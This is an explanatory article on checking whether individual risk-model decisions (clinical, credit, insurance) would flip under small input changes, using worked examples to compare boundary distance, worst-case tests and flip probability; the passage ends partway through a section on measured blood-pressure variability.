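# Testing risk predictions by searching for nearby inputs that change the decision

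## Risk scores, thresholds and the decision boundary

A risk-prediction model takes facts about a person or a case and returns the probability of some future or hidden event, such as a heart attack within ten years, a missed loan payment or a malignant tumour. Doctors, lenders, insurers and courts use these models to help decide whom to treat, lend to, cover or release. To turn the probability into a decision, the user chooses a cut-off, and people above it get a different decision from people below it. Someone may fall just short of the cut-off because of one high or low blood-pressure reading, or an income figure that a clerk rounded down. A simple way to find such people is to change the facts a little, run the model again, and look for a version of the case that gets the other decision.

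### The risk score

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual medical risk model as a regression formula or machine-learning algorithm that takes several inputs and outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. A model is calibrated if its scores match the frequencies that doctors later observe. Among 100 women to whom a calibrated model gives a 30% risk of cancer, about 30 will have it. The score describes the group of women who share it, and each woman in the group either has cancer or does not.

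Real models have several inputs. American cardiologists use a set of formulas called PREVENT to estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease. *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* lists the inputs to the basic version: age, two cholesterol measurements, systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading), kidney function, diabetes, smoking, and current treatment for blood pressure or cholesterol.

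Two inputs are enough to show how the parts fit together. The following model is invented, and its coefficients come from no clinical data. It gives the risk of cardiovascular disease within ten years:

log-odds = −8.2 + 0.05 × age + 0.02 × systolic blood pressure

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). A model of this form is a logistic regression. Each year of age adds 0.05 to the log-odds and each millimetre of mercury (mmHg) of pressure adds 0.02, whatever the value of the other input.

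Patient A is 60 years old and has a systolic pressure of 145. The log-odds are −8.2 + 3.0 + 2.9 = −2.3, which is a risk score of 9.1%. Patient B is also 60 but has a pressure of 125, which gives log-odds of −2.7 and a risk score of 6.3%.

### The threshold

A clinic turns the score into a decision by picking a threshold and intervening when the score reaches it. Suppose the clinic using the invented model offers treatment at a risk of 10% or more. Neither A nor B qualifies. In England, *Quality statement 3* from NICE, the national body that sets standards for health care, uses the same threshold. It provides for cholesterol-lowering medicine for adults whose ten-year cardiovascular risk is 10% or more.

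A threshold implies a view about which mistakes are worse. Wynants and colleagues work this out for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They count cost as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness: 95 if doctors leave a cancer untreated, 15 if they treat it, 5 if they operate on a harmless tumour, and 0 if they rightly leave one alone. For a woman whose risk is p, intervening has an expected cost of 15p + 5(1 − p), and waiting has an expected cost of 95p. The two are equal when 5(1 − p) = 80p, so p = 5/85, or about 6%. Above that, surgery is the better bet. The general rule for a calibrated model is

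threshold = harm of an unneeded intervention / (harm of an unneeded intervention + benefit of a needed one)

The rule also lets us infer the trade-off behind a given threshold. A clinic that treats patients whose risk is at least 10% is acting as if the benefit of treating one patient who needs it equals the harm of treating nine who don't.

Many thresholds have no such reasoning behind them. Software often uses 0.5 by default, which *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) calls a convention. It is well motivated if the two kinds of error do equal damage and the model is correctly specified. The same paper cites an American breast cancer guideline that moves from yearly surveillance to preventive treatment at a predicted risk of 0.017, a threshold it describes as curious because it doesn't vary with the patient's age or other illnesses. *The hidden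 risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* argues that guidelines favour memorable figures over the ones that would minimise risk.

The threshold is also separate from the model, and the same scores lead to very different decisions under different thresholds. With a threshold of 6%, ADNEX picks out 98% of the women with cancer and correctly clears 61% of those without it. At 50%, the figures are 76% and 90%. A model can also have more than one threshold. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) allows for several, and the 2026 American cholesterol guideline divides PREVENT scores into four bands at 3%, 5% and 10%. *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline*, a commentary on those rules, warns against using the score alone to decide treatment, since doctors are meant to weigh family history and other findings as well for patients in the middle bands.

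When official thresholds change, some people change risk category. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* classified the same 6,098 adults twice, first using the old American formulas with the 2013 thresholds and then using PREVENT with the 2026 thresholds. The switch moved 16.4% of them to a lower category and 13.1% to a higher one, so nearly three in ten changed category with no change in their health. Because the formulas and thresholds changed together, the figures don't separate the effects of the two.

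Any threshold separates people who are nearly alike. Wynants and colleagues object to risk groups in general because two patients with similar scores on opposite sides of the threshold may get different treatment, while everyone on one side counts as the same. In the invented clinic, scores of 1% and 9.9% lead to the same decision, and a score of 10.1% leads to the opposite one.

### From the threshold to a boundary

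The threshold is a value of the risk score, but its effect on patients is easier to see by plotting their inputs. On a plot with age on one axis and blood pressure on the other, each patient is a point. The threshold separates the region where scores are at least 10% from the region where they are lower. The line between the two regions is the decision boundary.

For the invented model it takes one step of algebra to find. A risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and the logarithm of 1/9 is −2.197. The boundary is therefore every combination of age and pressure for which

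0.05 × age + 0.02 × systolic blood pressure = 6.003

This is a straight line through 175.1 mmHg at age 50, 150.1 at age 60 and 125.1 at age 70, so each extra year of age lowers the pressure needed for treatment by 2.5 mmHg. If the clinic lowered its threshold to 8%, the line would keep its slope but cross age 60 at 137.9 mmHg, and Patient A would be offered treatment.

Two measures describe how close a patient is to the other decision. The score margin is the difference between the model's risk score and the threshold. The boundary distance is the distance from the patient's inputs to the nearest inputs that get a different decision.

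| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 60 | 60 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 145 mmHg | 125 mmHg |
| Log-odds | −2.3 | −2.7 |
| Risk score | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| Score margin | 0.9 percentage points | 3.7 percentage points |
| Extra pressure needed to reach 10% | 5.1 mmHg | 25.1 mmHg |
| Extra age needed to reach 10% | 2.1 years | 10.1 years |

The pressure figures come from dividing the gap in log-odds by 0.02. For A that is (−2.197 + 2.3) / 0.02, or about 5.1, and for B it is (−2.197 + 2.7) / 0.02, or about 25.1. Each of these distances measures a change in a single input. A distance that combines inputs needs a rule for how many years equal how many mmHg. Once all inputs are on a common scale, the shortest distance to a straight boundary is the gap in log-odds divided by the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients.

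The distances are more useful to a doctor than the margins. A doctor can compare a distance of 5.1 mmHg with how much a patient's readings vary between visits, but a margin of 0.9 percentage points means little on its own.

### Flat, stepped and curved boundaries

The boundary is a straight line because the model is a logistic regression with two inputs. With three inputs it is a flat plane, and with more it is the equivalent of a plane in more dimensions. This holds as long as the formula uses the inputs unchanged; squared terms or products of inputs make the boundary curve. Other kinds of model have boundaries of other shapes.

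A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one input, such as whether the pressure is above 150 or the age is above 55. Kumar (2026) explains in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* that each path through the questions ends in a box with sides parallel to the axes. The region that gets a "yes" is a collection of these boxes, and its boundary is made up of pieces of their sides. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees, both common choices for tabular data, average or add up many trees. Their scores are constant inside each of many small boxes and jump at the edges, so the boundary looks like a staircase.

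Trees therefore handle a slanted line badly. *Neural Rule Ensembles* (2020) gives an example in which a line at 45 degrees perfectly separates two groups of points. An ensemble of axis-parallel rules can only approximate that line, and improving the fit requires adding more rules. The invented model's boundary also slants, so a tree ensemble trained on its decisions would turn the line into steps. For a patient near one of the steps, the score might stay the same over several mmHg and then jump past the threshold with the next one. The slope of the score at the patient's own reading would not reveal the jump, because the slope is zero inside a box.

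A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function after each layer. In the common ReLU network, that function replaces negative values with zero. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*, start from the known fact that such a network's output is continuous and piecewise linear for any choice of weights. The boundary at a given threshold is therefore normally a set of flat pieces joined at angles. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) acknowledges that it may seem strange to discuss the curvature of such a boundary, since the exact value is everywhere either zero or undefined. At a large enough scale, however, many small flat pieces together resemble a curved surface. When researchers report the boundary's curvature, they have measured a smooth approximation to it.

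Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured these surfaces in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. At every boundary point they examined, the surface bent towards the original image in some directions and away from it in others. The training method affected both the surface's distance from the image and its curvature much more than the network's architecture or accuracy did, so two networks with equal test accuracy can have quite different boundaries. The measurements are for photographs with thousands of pixel values and don't provide figures for a credit or hospital model with a dozen inputs. But in those models too, if the boundary is bent, the distance to the other decision depends on the direction, and a single formula like the one for the straight line no longer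 gives it.

The boundary's shape also affects whether the score margin can stand in for the boundary distance. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024), a study of deep image classifiers, calls a model margin-consistent if ranking all cases by score margin gives the same order as ranking them by boundary distance. The invented model is margin-consistent exactly when its margins are in log-odds, because everyone's distance is then the margin divided by the same constant. No such constant exists for a stepped or bent boundary. A small change in the inputs can cross a wide margin where the score climbs steeply, but crossing a narrow margin can take a large change where the score is nearly level.

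### The rejected applicant

Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, give the example of an insurer that uses a model to decide who is eligible for a product. If a rejected applicant objects, it would help the insurer to be able to show that slightly different inputs would have led to the same decision. Scher and Trügler suggest that the insurer might check every prediction this way as a precaution and treat the less robust ones differently, for instance by having a person assess them, to avoid liability.

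The insurer is asking whether slightly different inputs would change the rejection, which it can work out the same day using only the model and the application form. The answer doesn't show whether the rejection was correct. The insurer often can't find that out, because it never sees the claims of someone it did not insure.

Applicants have an interest in the same calculation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. European data-protection law gave her a right to an explanation, and the Court of Justice held that a complex mathematical formula would not count as one. The Court added that the national court could decide that it was enough to tell her how much her personal data would have had to differ to change the result. This is close to telling her, in plain words, her distance from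 the decision boundary. However, the judgment concerns what a refused person can understand, and does not require firms to test their decisions for stability.

A check that serves the insurer has three steps, and the two patients can go through them as well as any applicant.

1. **Define the neighbourhood.** This is the set of changed inputs that count as small variations of the original. Suppose the clinic accepts that a blood-pressure reading can be off by up to 10 mmHg in either direction, and treats age as known. Patient A's neighbourhood then runs from 135 to 155 mmHg, and patient B's from 115 to 135.
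2. **Search it for a crossing**, meaning an input in the neighbourhood that gets the other decision. In the invented model the score always rises with pressure, so one calculation at the top of each range is enough. At 155 mmHg A's score is 10.9%, which is a crossing. At 135 mmHg B's is 7.6%, and B's neighbourhood contains none. For a model whose workings are hidden, Scher and Trügler draw many random inputs from the neighbourhood, run the model on each, and count the share that change the decision, which estimates the flip probability.
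3. **Act on what the search finds.** B's decision can stand as far as this check goes. A's case gets a flag, so that the model alone does not decide it, and the obvious next move is to take A's blood pressure again.

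## What it means for a single prediction to be robust

Loosely speaking, a prediction is robust if small changes to the input don't change the decision. Researchers have defined this precisely in at least four ways, and these measures can give conflicting results for the same patient. Below, x is the original input, such as patient A's age and blood pressure, and f(x) is the decision that the model and threshold together produce.

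### Four definitions

Under the strictest definition, a prediction is robust only if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the neighbourhood, so a single crossing makes it fail, however unlikely that crossing is. This is usually called worst-case or adversarial robustness, because the idea grew out of research on attackers who alter an image slightly to fool a classifier. In the clinic's 10 mmHg check, patient A's prediction failed this test and patient B's passed.

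Boundary distance has an exact definition too:

boundary distance = the smallest d(x, x′) among all x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here d is any distance measure the user chooses. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, use the straight-line length of the change. The distance to the boundary also determines the result of the worst-case test for a neighbourhood of any size, since a neighbourhood with a smaller radius contains no input that changes the decision. A's reading is 5.1 mmHg from the boundary, so the prediction passes if the clinic allows for errors of 5 mmHg and fails if it allows for 6. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, therefore treats both the distance and the test as worst-case measures, separate from the probability that a random change to the input changes the decision.

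That probability is the flip probability. Calculating it takes more than a range of possible errors, because the user also has to say how likely each error is. Let p(e) be the probability density of an error e in this particular case, and let L(e) be 1 if f(x + e) differs from f(x) and 0 if it doesn't. Then

flip probability = ∫ L(e) p(e) de

The integral is the total probability of errors that would change the decision. Scher and Trügler define robustness as one minus this probability. The equation printed in their paper also divides the integral by ∫ L(e) de, the size of the region where the decision differs. This division appears to be a mistake. When the decision boundary is straight, that region is infinitely large, so dividing by its size would always give zero, and the worked solutions in their appendix omit the division.

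If the patients' ages are exact, A's decision changes when the true blood pressure is at least 5.1 mmHg above the reading, and B's changes when it is at least 25.1 mmHg above. If blood-pressure errors are also normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, the probability of an error that large is 26% for A (0.64 standard deviations) and 0.08% for B (3.14 standard deviations).

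A general formula exists for linear models whose inputs all have independent normal errors of the same standard deviation σ. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, extend it to models with many classes. For two classes it is

flip probability = Φ(−gap in log-odds / (σ × length of the coefficient vector))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With only blood pressure uncertain, the length is the pressure coefficient, 0.02. For A this gives Φ(−0.103 / 0.16) = Φ(−0.64), or 26% again.

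The 26% is the probability that A's true pressure lies on the other side of the boundary, if true pressures scatter around the reading the same way the errors do. The probability that a second reading would reverse the decision is slightly different, because the second reading has its own error. Its standard deviation around the first reading is 8 × √2, or 11.3 mmHg, so the chance of a reversal is about 32% for A and 1.3% for B.

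A fourth measure counts features, meaning the model's separate inputs. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, define the robustness of a decision as the smallest number of features whose values must change to flip it. In one of their examples, a small decision tree classifies a patient called Susan as susceptible to a disease. She is 55 or older, has blood type A and is overweight. Changing her age group alone would flip the decision, so its robustness is one. If her age group stayed the same, her weight and blood type would both have to change to flip it.

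The size of the change doesn't affect the count. Patients A and B both score one, because a high enough blood pressure would get either of them treated. A patient can score two only if the inputs have limits. If the model accepted only ages from 40 to 75 and pressures from 90 to 180, a 45-year-old with a pressure of 110 would score two, because raising only the age to 75 or only the pressure to 180 would leave the risk below 10%. Counting is most useful for inputs such as blood type or occupation, which have no natural distance between values, and for mistakes such as a tick in the wrong box.

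| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing within 10 mmHg | Yes | No |
| Boundary distance, changing pressure only | 5.1 mmHg | 25.1 mmHg |
| Flip probability, normal errors with standard deviation 8 mmHg | 26% | 0.08% |
| Fewest features to change | 1 | 1 |

B has no crossing within 10 mmHg but still has a small flip probability, because a normal distribution allows errors larger than 10 mmHg. If both measures use the same neighbourhood, the worst-case test fails when the flip probability is above zero, as Han and colleagues point out. They compare an input where 99% of the surrounding inputs keep the same class with one where only 1% do. Both fail the worst-case test, although a random error is far more likely to change the second input's class.

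### Average robustness and accuracy

All four measures describe one prediction, but many papers use "robustness" for a property of a whole model. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, calls robustness at a single input local and robustness across all inputs global. Global robustness is often calculated by averaging local robustness. For example, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines a classifier's robustness as its average boundary distance. A clinic could likewise average its patients' flip probabilities, but if half the patients were like A and half like B, the average would be 13%, which is far from the flip probability of either group.

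A robust prediction can still be wrong. A lender's model that rejects everyone never changes its decision, but it's wrong about every applicant who would have repaid. More realistic models also make stable mistakes. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) tested whether decisions about tables stayed the same when the input was rewritten. In two of its tasks, classifying rows and spotting anomalies, 17–23% of all decisions were stable and wrong. On TabFact, a benchmark for checking statements against tables, the figure was 4–5%. Rewrites are different from measurement errors, so these percentages don't apply to a hospital or credit model. But a search for decision changes can't find stable mistakes, because the decision stays the same throughout the neighbourhood.

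Unstable decisions don't always reduce accuracy. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) measured how often language models changed their answers when health questions were altered. Under one type of alteration, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano each changed about 19.5% of their answers, but Qwen's accuracy fell by 6 percentage points and GPT's by 8. Qwen more often replaced one wrong answer with another. A model with only two possible decisions can't do that, but it can change from a wrong decision to a right one.

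Some definitions of robustness also require the prediction to be correct. Research on images often compares the model's answer on the altered image with the correct label, so an image that the model already gets wrong counts as having no robustness. This works when the correct label is available, but nobody knows whether patient A will have a heart attack. Scher and Trügler therefore compare the decision on the changed input only with the original decision.

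Two similar terms refer to changes in the model while the patient's data stay fixed. In *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026), "local robustness" concerns changes to the probability distribution that the model uses. The "decision flip rate" in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) is how often refitted versions of a model disagree about one patient.

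### Why distance can mislead

An earlier method called CERTIFAI scores the robustness of each prediction by its distance from the nearest crossing. Scher and Trügler argue that this is the wrong measure for changes that happen by accident, such as sensor noise, measurement errors and mistakes in data processing. Their argument runs as follows:

1. For accidental changes, a robust prediction is one that such a change is unlikely to flip.
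2. The chance of a flip is the total probability of all the errors that lead to a crossing. Many unlikely errors can add up to as much as a few likely ones.
3. Boundary distance depends only on the nearest crossing.
4. The boundary of a non-linear model bends, so two cases at the same distance can have different amounts of the other decision's territory around them.
5. Errors are larger in some directions than in others, and larger for some cases than for others. Two cases can therefore have different flip probabilities even if the boundary looks the same from both.
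6. Distance can therefore rank two predictions in the wrong order.

Scher and Trügler illustrate the fourth step with a right-angled boundary, such as a small decision tree produces. Suppose a lender accepts applicants only if their income and savings both exceed a limit, and the errors in the two figures are independent and normal. The table shows three invented applicants, with all distances in standard deviations of the errors.

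| | Applicant C | Applicant D | Applicant E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 above the limit | 1 above the limit | 0.71 below the limit |
| Savings | Far above the limit | 1 above the limit | 0.71 below the limit |
| Decision | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Boundary distance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip probability | 16% | 29% | 6% |

An error in either figure could get D rejected, but only an error in income could change the decision for C. E would be accepted only if both errors favored acceptance. The distance is the same for all three, but D's decision is about five times as likely to flip as E's.

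Patient A illustrates the fifth step. If the 145 mmHg were the average of four independent readings, the standard deviation of its error would be 4 mmHg instead of 8. The distance would still be 5.1 mmHg, but the flip probability would drop from 26% to 10%.

Scher and Trügler consider measuring robustness by the probability density of the errors at the nearest crossing instead of the distance to it. They show that this accounts for unequal errors but not for bent boundaries. The density is, for example, identical for C, D and E.

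Distance to the boundary determines the flip probability when the boundary is flat and the errors are normal, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction and for every case. The flip probability is then Φ(−distance/σ), so it always falls as distance increases. The same formula can be used to calculate distance from the flip probability. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, calculate that if 1% of random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 cross a flat boundary, the boundary is about 0.23 away.

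Unequal errors are also manageable when the boundary is flat. The user can measure each input in units of its own error and adjust for correlations between errors, and Han and colleagues' formula extends to this case. So for a logistic regression, the fifth step is a reason to rescale the distance rather than abandon it. Scher and Trügler accept that a better distance function would partly solve the problem of unequal errors, but not that of bent boundaries.

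The boundary's bending matters more when it is sharp at the scale of the errors. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the link between random errors and boundary distance still holds approximately in a non-linear model if the curvature is small enough. Ford and colleagues checked the link in neural networks that classify photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% misclassification rate, then searched for the nearest misclassified image. Most results were close to what a flat boundary would give.

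This counts against Scher and Trügler's fourth step, but the agreement was weaker for single images. In one example, the flat-boundary formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, and the search found one at 0.159. A discrepancy that large could easily change the order in which a clinic ranks its patients. Neither group tested tree ensembles, whose boundaries have many corners, like the lender's.

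### Tests on flowers, radar and fog

Scher and Trügler compared distance with flip probability on three data sets. One was Iris, a collection of flower measurements, which they reduced to two species. They trained a random forest of ten small trees on two-thirds of the flowers and tested it on the rest. Another was Ionosphere, a set of radar signals with 32 numerical features, on which they trained a neural network with two hidden layers. For each test case, they used an existing algorithm to find a nearby input that changed the prediction, and estimated the flip probability from 10,000 random errors. They made up the errors, which were normally distributed, and repeated the comparison with larger and smaller ones.

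On both sets, the two measures ranked the cases somewhat differently. Their agreement depended on the size of the errors and was best at a size determined by the classifier. There is no reason to expect errors of that size in a real application. Many flip probabilities were also close to zero even though the distances varied, because once a case is far from the boundary, moving it further away hardly changes its flip probability.

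Making the errors correlated and larger in some directions changed the robustness estimates for Iris but made little difference for Ionosphere, so the fifth step of the argument matters more for some models than for others.

The third test used real estimates of error. Scher and Trügler trained a neural network to predict whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria would be below 10 km, using ten weather variables for every hour of 2022. The variables came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a grid of squares about 25 km wide. For each hour, ERA5 has a best estimate and ten alternative versions, whose spread shows how uncertain the estimate is. Scher and Trügler could therefore give every hour its own error distribution, including correlations between variables.

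The flip probability was almost zero for many of the hours and never above 50%. Scher and Trügler note that distance could not have revealed this, since it isn't a probability. The 50% ceiling is what we would expect from a boundary with only gentle bends, because a flip probability can't exceed 50% when the boundary is flat and the errors are normal and centred on the original input.

These tests confirm that the two measures rank cases differently, but some of the disagreement may have another cause. The algorithms only approximate the nearest crossing, so they may have overestimated some distances. Ten versions of the weather are also few for estimating how errors in ten variables are correlated. The study did not check its flip probabilities against repeated measurements of the same thing. It treats flip probability as the right measure by definition, but the accuracy of each estimate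 depends on the error distribution behind it.

### When the worst case is the better test

The flip probability is only as accurate as the assumed distribution of measurement errors, and users often don't know the true distribution. If the standard deviation of the blood-pressure errors were 12 mmHg, A's flip probability would be 33%. If the monitor always read 6 mmHg too low, A's true pressure would be 151 mmHg and the decision would certainly change. The worst-case test requires only the limits of the error, so users can run it without knowing the distribution.

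Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, take a set of possible error distributions and score the model under the one where it keeps the right answer least often. This score can't be lower than the worst-case score, and the two are equal if the set includes every distribution within the error limits, even one that always produces the same error. Someone who knows the limits of the errors but nothing about their likelihood is therefore left with the worst-case score.

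Most users know a little more than that. A clinic might be confident that its monitor's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation between 4 and 12 mmHg. It could then use the highest flip probability in that range, which is 33% for A and 1.8% for B. Wang and colleagues do something similar for image classifiers by searching a flexible family of distributions. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, they allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16 steps out of 255. Among images the network had classified correctly, 95% of the answers stayed the same under ordinary random noise, 76% under the worst distribution they found, and none under a deliberate attack. The 76% may be too high, since their search could have missed a worse distribution.

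Random noise has to be much larger than a deliberate attack to change a prediction, partly because of the number of inputs. Fawzi and colleagues show that when the decision boundary is flat, a change in a random direction must be roughly √d times as long as the shortest change that crosses it, where d is the number of inputs. This factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 3.5 for a loan application with 12 inputs. The results of the two kinds of test should therefore differ much less for the loan application than for the image.

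The worst-case test is also the right one when somebody can choose the input. An applicant who learns the lender's income limit may round a salary up to reach it, and a broker may submit several versions of a form until one succeeds. The probability of a random error is irrelevant here. The test should show whether the applicant or broker can change the decision, and the distance to the decision boundary measures how large a lie that would take. Zhao makes the same distinction, with worst-case measures for malicious settings and probabilities for ordinary ones.

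The worst-case test can be too strict for honest mistakes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training against worst-case changes as overly conservative and proposes robustness to most changes rather than all. If a clinic applied the worst-case test to single predictions and widened its range from 10 to 30 mmHg to be safe, it would flag patient B as well as A. Yet if errors have a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, fewer than one in a thousand would change B's decision.

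## Which changes to an input count as small

The result of a check depends on the neighbourhood as much as on the model. Neither an error of 5 mmHg nor a two-year delay changes Patient A's decision on its own, but the two together raise the risk score to 10.9%, past the clinic's threshold. A firm can make its decisions look stable by choosing a narrow neighbourhood, so the choice needs a justification from outside the model.

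*TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating diagnostic models, describes robustness checks as tests with small, plausible changes that reflect common noise in clinical data. Each input needs its own numerical definition of "small" and "plausible".

### Putting the inputs on one scale

A rule such as "change every input by up to 5%" must specify what the 5% is a percentage of. One option is the input's range, the gap between its lowest and highest values. *On the robustness of sparse counterfactual explanations to adverse perturbations* (Virgolin and Fracaros, 2023) uses a measure of this kind called Gower's distance. It divides the change in each numerical input by that input's range, counts a changed category as 1 and an unchanged one as 0, and averages the results.

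If the clinic's model accepts ages from 40 to 75 and pressures from 90 to 180, then 5% of each range is 1.75 years and 4.5 mmHg. A's decision changes if both inputs rise by that much, though neither increase alone is enough. But the clinic knows A's age, so about half of that shift comes from an age error that doesn't occur. Ranges also depend on extreme cases. Raising the upper age limit to 110 to admit one very old patient would double the age range, which would also double the age tolerance for everyone else.

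Another option, the standard deviation of each input across patients, is the wrong quantity for a robustness check because it measures how much patients differ from one another. Age, for example, varies widely between patients but contains almost no error. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment* rescales blood pressure and cholesterol by their standard deviations before fitting its model.

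The better unit is the standard deviation of the input's own error, so that an input without error isn't changed. For example, *Development of a blood-based extracellular vesicle classifier*, a study of a blood test for pancreatic cancer, measured how much each of seven proteins varied between readings and made 100 copies of the test data, altered to match that variation. The test's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with cancer above a random person without it, stayed between 0.962 and 0.971. This stability is reassuring about the test as a whole, but it doesn't show how many patients would have received a different result.

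### Boxes, ellipsoids and transition tables

The simplest neighbourhood sets a lower and an upper limit on each numerical input and allows all combinations within those limits. With two inputs this is a rectangle, and with more it is a box. The limits can be at different distances from the original value. Virgolin and Fracaros, for example, let a town's crime rate fall by up to 1% or rise by up to 5%.

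At the corner of a box, every input has its largest permitted error. Suppose the clinic's model had 12 inputs, and the permitted error in each could raise the log-odds by 0.05. At the worst corner the log-odds would rise by 0.6, enough to change the decision even for patient B, whose gap is 0.5. But 12 independent errors will hardly ever all reach their limits in the same direction.

An ellipsoid leaves out the corners. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the limits for single inputs, it contains every set of errors e₁, e₂ and so on for which

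(e₁/r₁)² + (e₂/r₂)² + … ≤ 1

With an ellipsoid, the largest change in a logistic regression's log-odds is the square root of the sum of the squares of the largest changes each input can cause alone. For the 12 inputs that is 0.05 × √12, or 0.17, which changes A's decision but not B's. But the limits must be wider than for a single input. To contain 95% of independent normal errors, an ellipsoid must extend 2.4 standard deviations in each direction for two inputs and 4.6 for twelve.

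Ellipsoids can also describe errors that occur together. Scher and Trügler suggest using a covariance matrix, a table that gives the variance of each error and shows how each pair varies together. If two inputs both raise the risk, and the permitted error in each can change the log-odds by up to 0.1, the largest combined change is 0.14 when the errors are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.8 it is 0.19, and with a correlation of −0.8 it is 0.06, because the errors mostly cancel out.

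Scher and Trügler propose a table of transition probabilities for categorical inputs. The invented figures below show what an insurer might use for smoking.

| Recorded as | Never smoked | Former smoker | Current smoker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never smoked | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Former smoker | 3% | 90% | 7% |
| Current smoker | 1% | 3% | 96% |

Each row shows the probabilities of a person's true smoking habits, given the record. If the insurer rejects only current smokers, a mistake in this input would reverse the decision for 1% of applicants recorded as never having smoked and 7% of those recorded as former smokers. Scher and Trügler describe the table as symmetric, but real mistakes may not be symmetric, since applicants have more reason to hide a smoking habit than to invent one.

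Virgolin and Fracaros use a simpler rule. They list the categories an input may change to, whatever its current value, and pick one at random. This rule needs no error rates, but it makes a rare mistake as likely as a common one. A transition table can also give an impossible change, such as from married to never married, a probability of zero.

### Inputs that cannot change on their own

Virgolin and Fracaros assume that inputs vary independently, an assumption they call simplistic. If one input depends on another, changing the second also changes the first, so the true neighbourhood may have a complicated shape.

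Some of these dependencies are simple arithmetic. Body mass index is weight divided by the square of height. Many laboratories don't measure LDL cholesterol directly but calculate it with the Friedewald equation, which in mmol/L is

LDL = total cholesterol − HDL − triglycerides / 2.2

When LDL is calculated from total cholesterol, a total cholesterol reading that is 0.3 too high makes the LDL figure 0.3 too high as well. A search should therefore change the measurements and recalculate everything that depends on them. If it changes LDL alone, it tests a set of results that the laboratory could never have reported.

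Limits on single inputs don't prevent impossible combinations. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk* discards total cholesterol below 1.75 or above 20 mmol/L and HDL below 0.3 or above 3.1 mmol/L as biologically implausible. A patient with total cholesterol of 1.8 and HDL of 3.0 is within both limits, but the combination is impossible because HDL is part of total cholesterol. The search needs a separate rule for each such pair, such as keeping HDL below total cholesterol and diastolic blood pressure below systolic.

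Other combinations are possible but absent from the data. Li, Huang and Pan (2026) encountered this problem in *Stability and robustness of minimal majority vote interpretable ensembles*, with models that take a majority vote among a few one-question rules. They turned the inputs of six public data sets into yes-or-no values by splitting each numeric input at its median. To test robustness, they reversed each value independently with a probability of 20%. In the four data sets with eight inputs, only about one case in six would have stayed unchanged. Average accuracy had ranged from 75% to 85% across the data sets, and it fell to between 67% and 72%.

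Li and colleagues also checked whether the altered cases still resembled the training data. The share that fell within the observed data dropped by an average of 0.06 on one data set and 0.51 on another, with the rest in between. They therefore describe the accuracy figures as stress tests under unfamiliar conditions. Where a model had no training data, a change in its decision may be an accident of how the algorithm extrapolates.

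An unfamiliar combination can still be realistic, though. Eight yes-or-no inputs allow 256 combinations, and one of the data sets had only 208 cases, so some ordinary combinations were bound to be missing. Discarding every unfamiliar input would also remove patients with rare but real combinations of conditions.

Virgolin and Fracaros mention a more selective test by Laugel and colleagues, which accepts a crossing only if some path connects it to a real training case without passing through the decision boundary. A crossing that fails lies in an isolated region of the model's output that contains no real training case. A sensible check would report such crossings separately and flag only changes that could happen to the patient.

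### Where the sizes come from

The most direct evidence comes from measuring the same person twice. Mamun, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Within‐Visit Blood Pressure Variability and Protocol‐Dependent Hypertension Screening Classification*, analysed a 2009–2010 health survey in Bangladesh in which staff took three blood-pressure readings from each of 9,275 adults during one visit. The researchers compared the first reading with the average of the other two, counting pressure as raised if it was at least 140 systolic or 90 diastolic.

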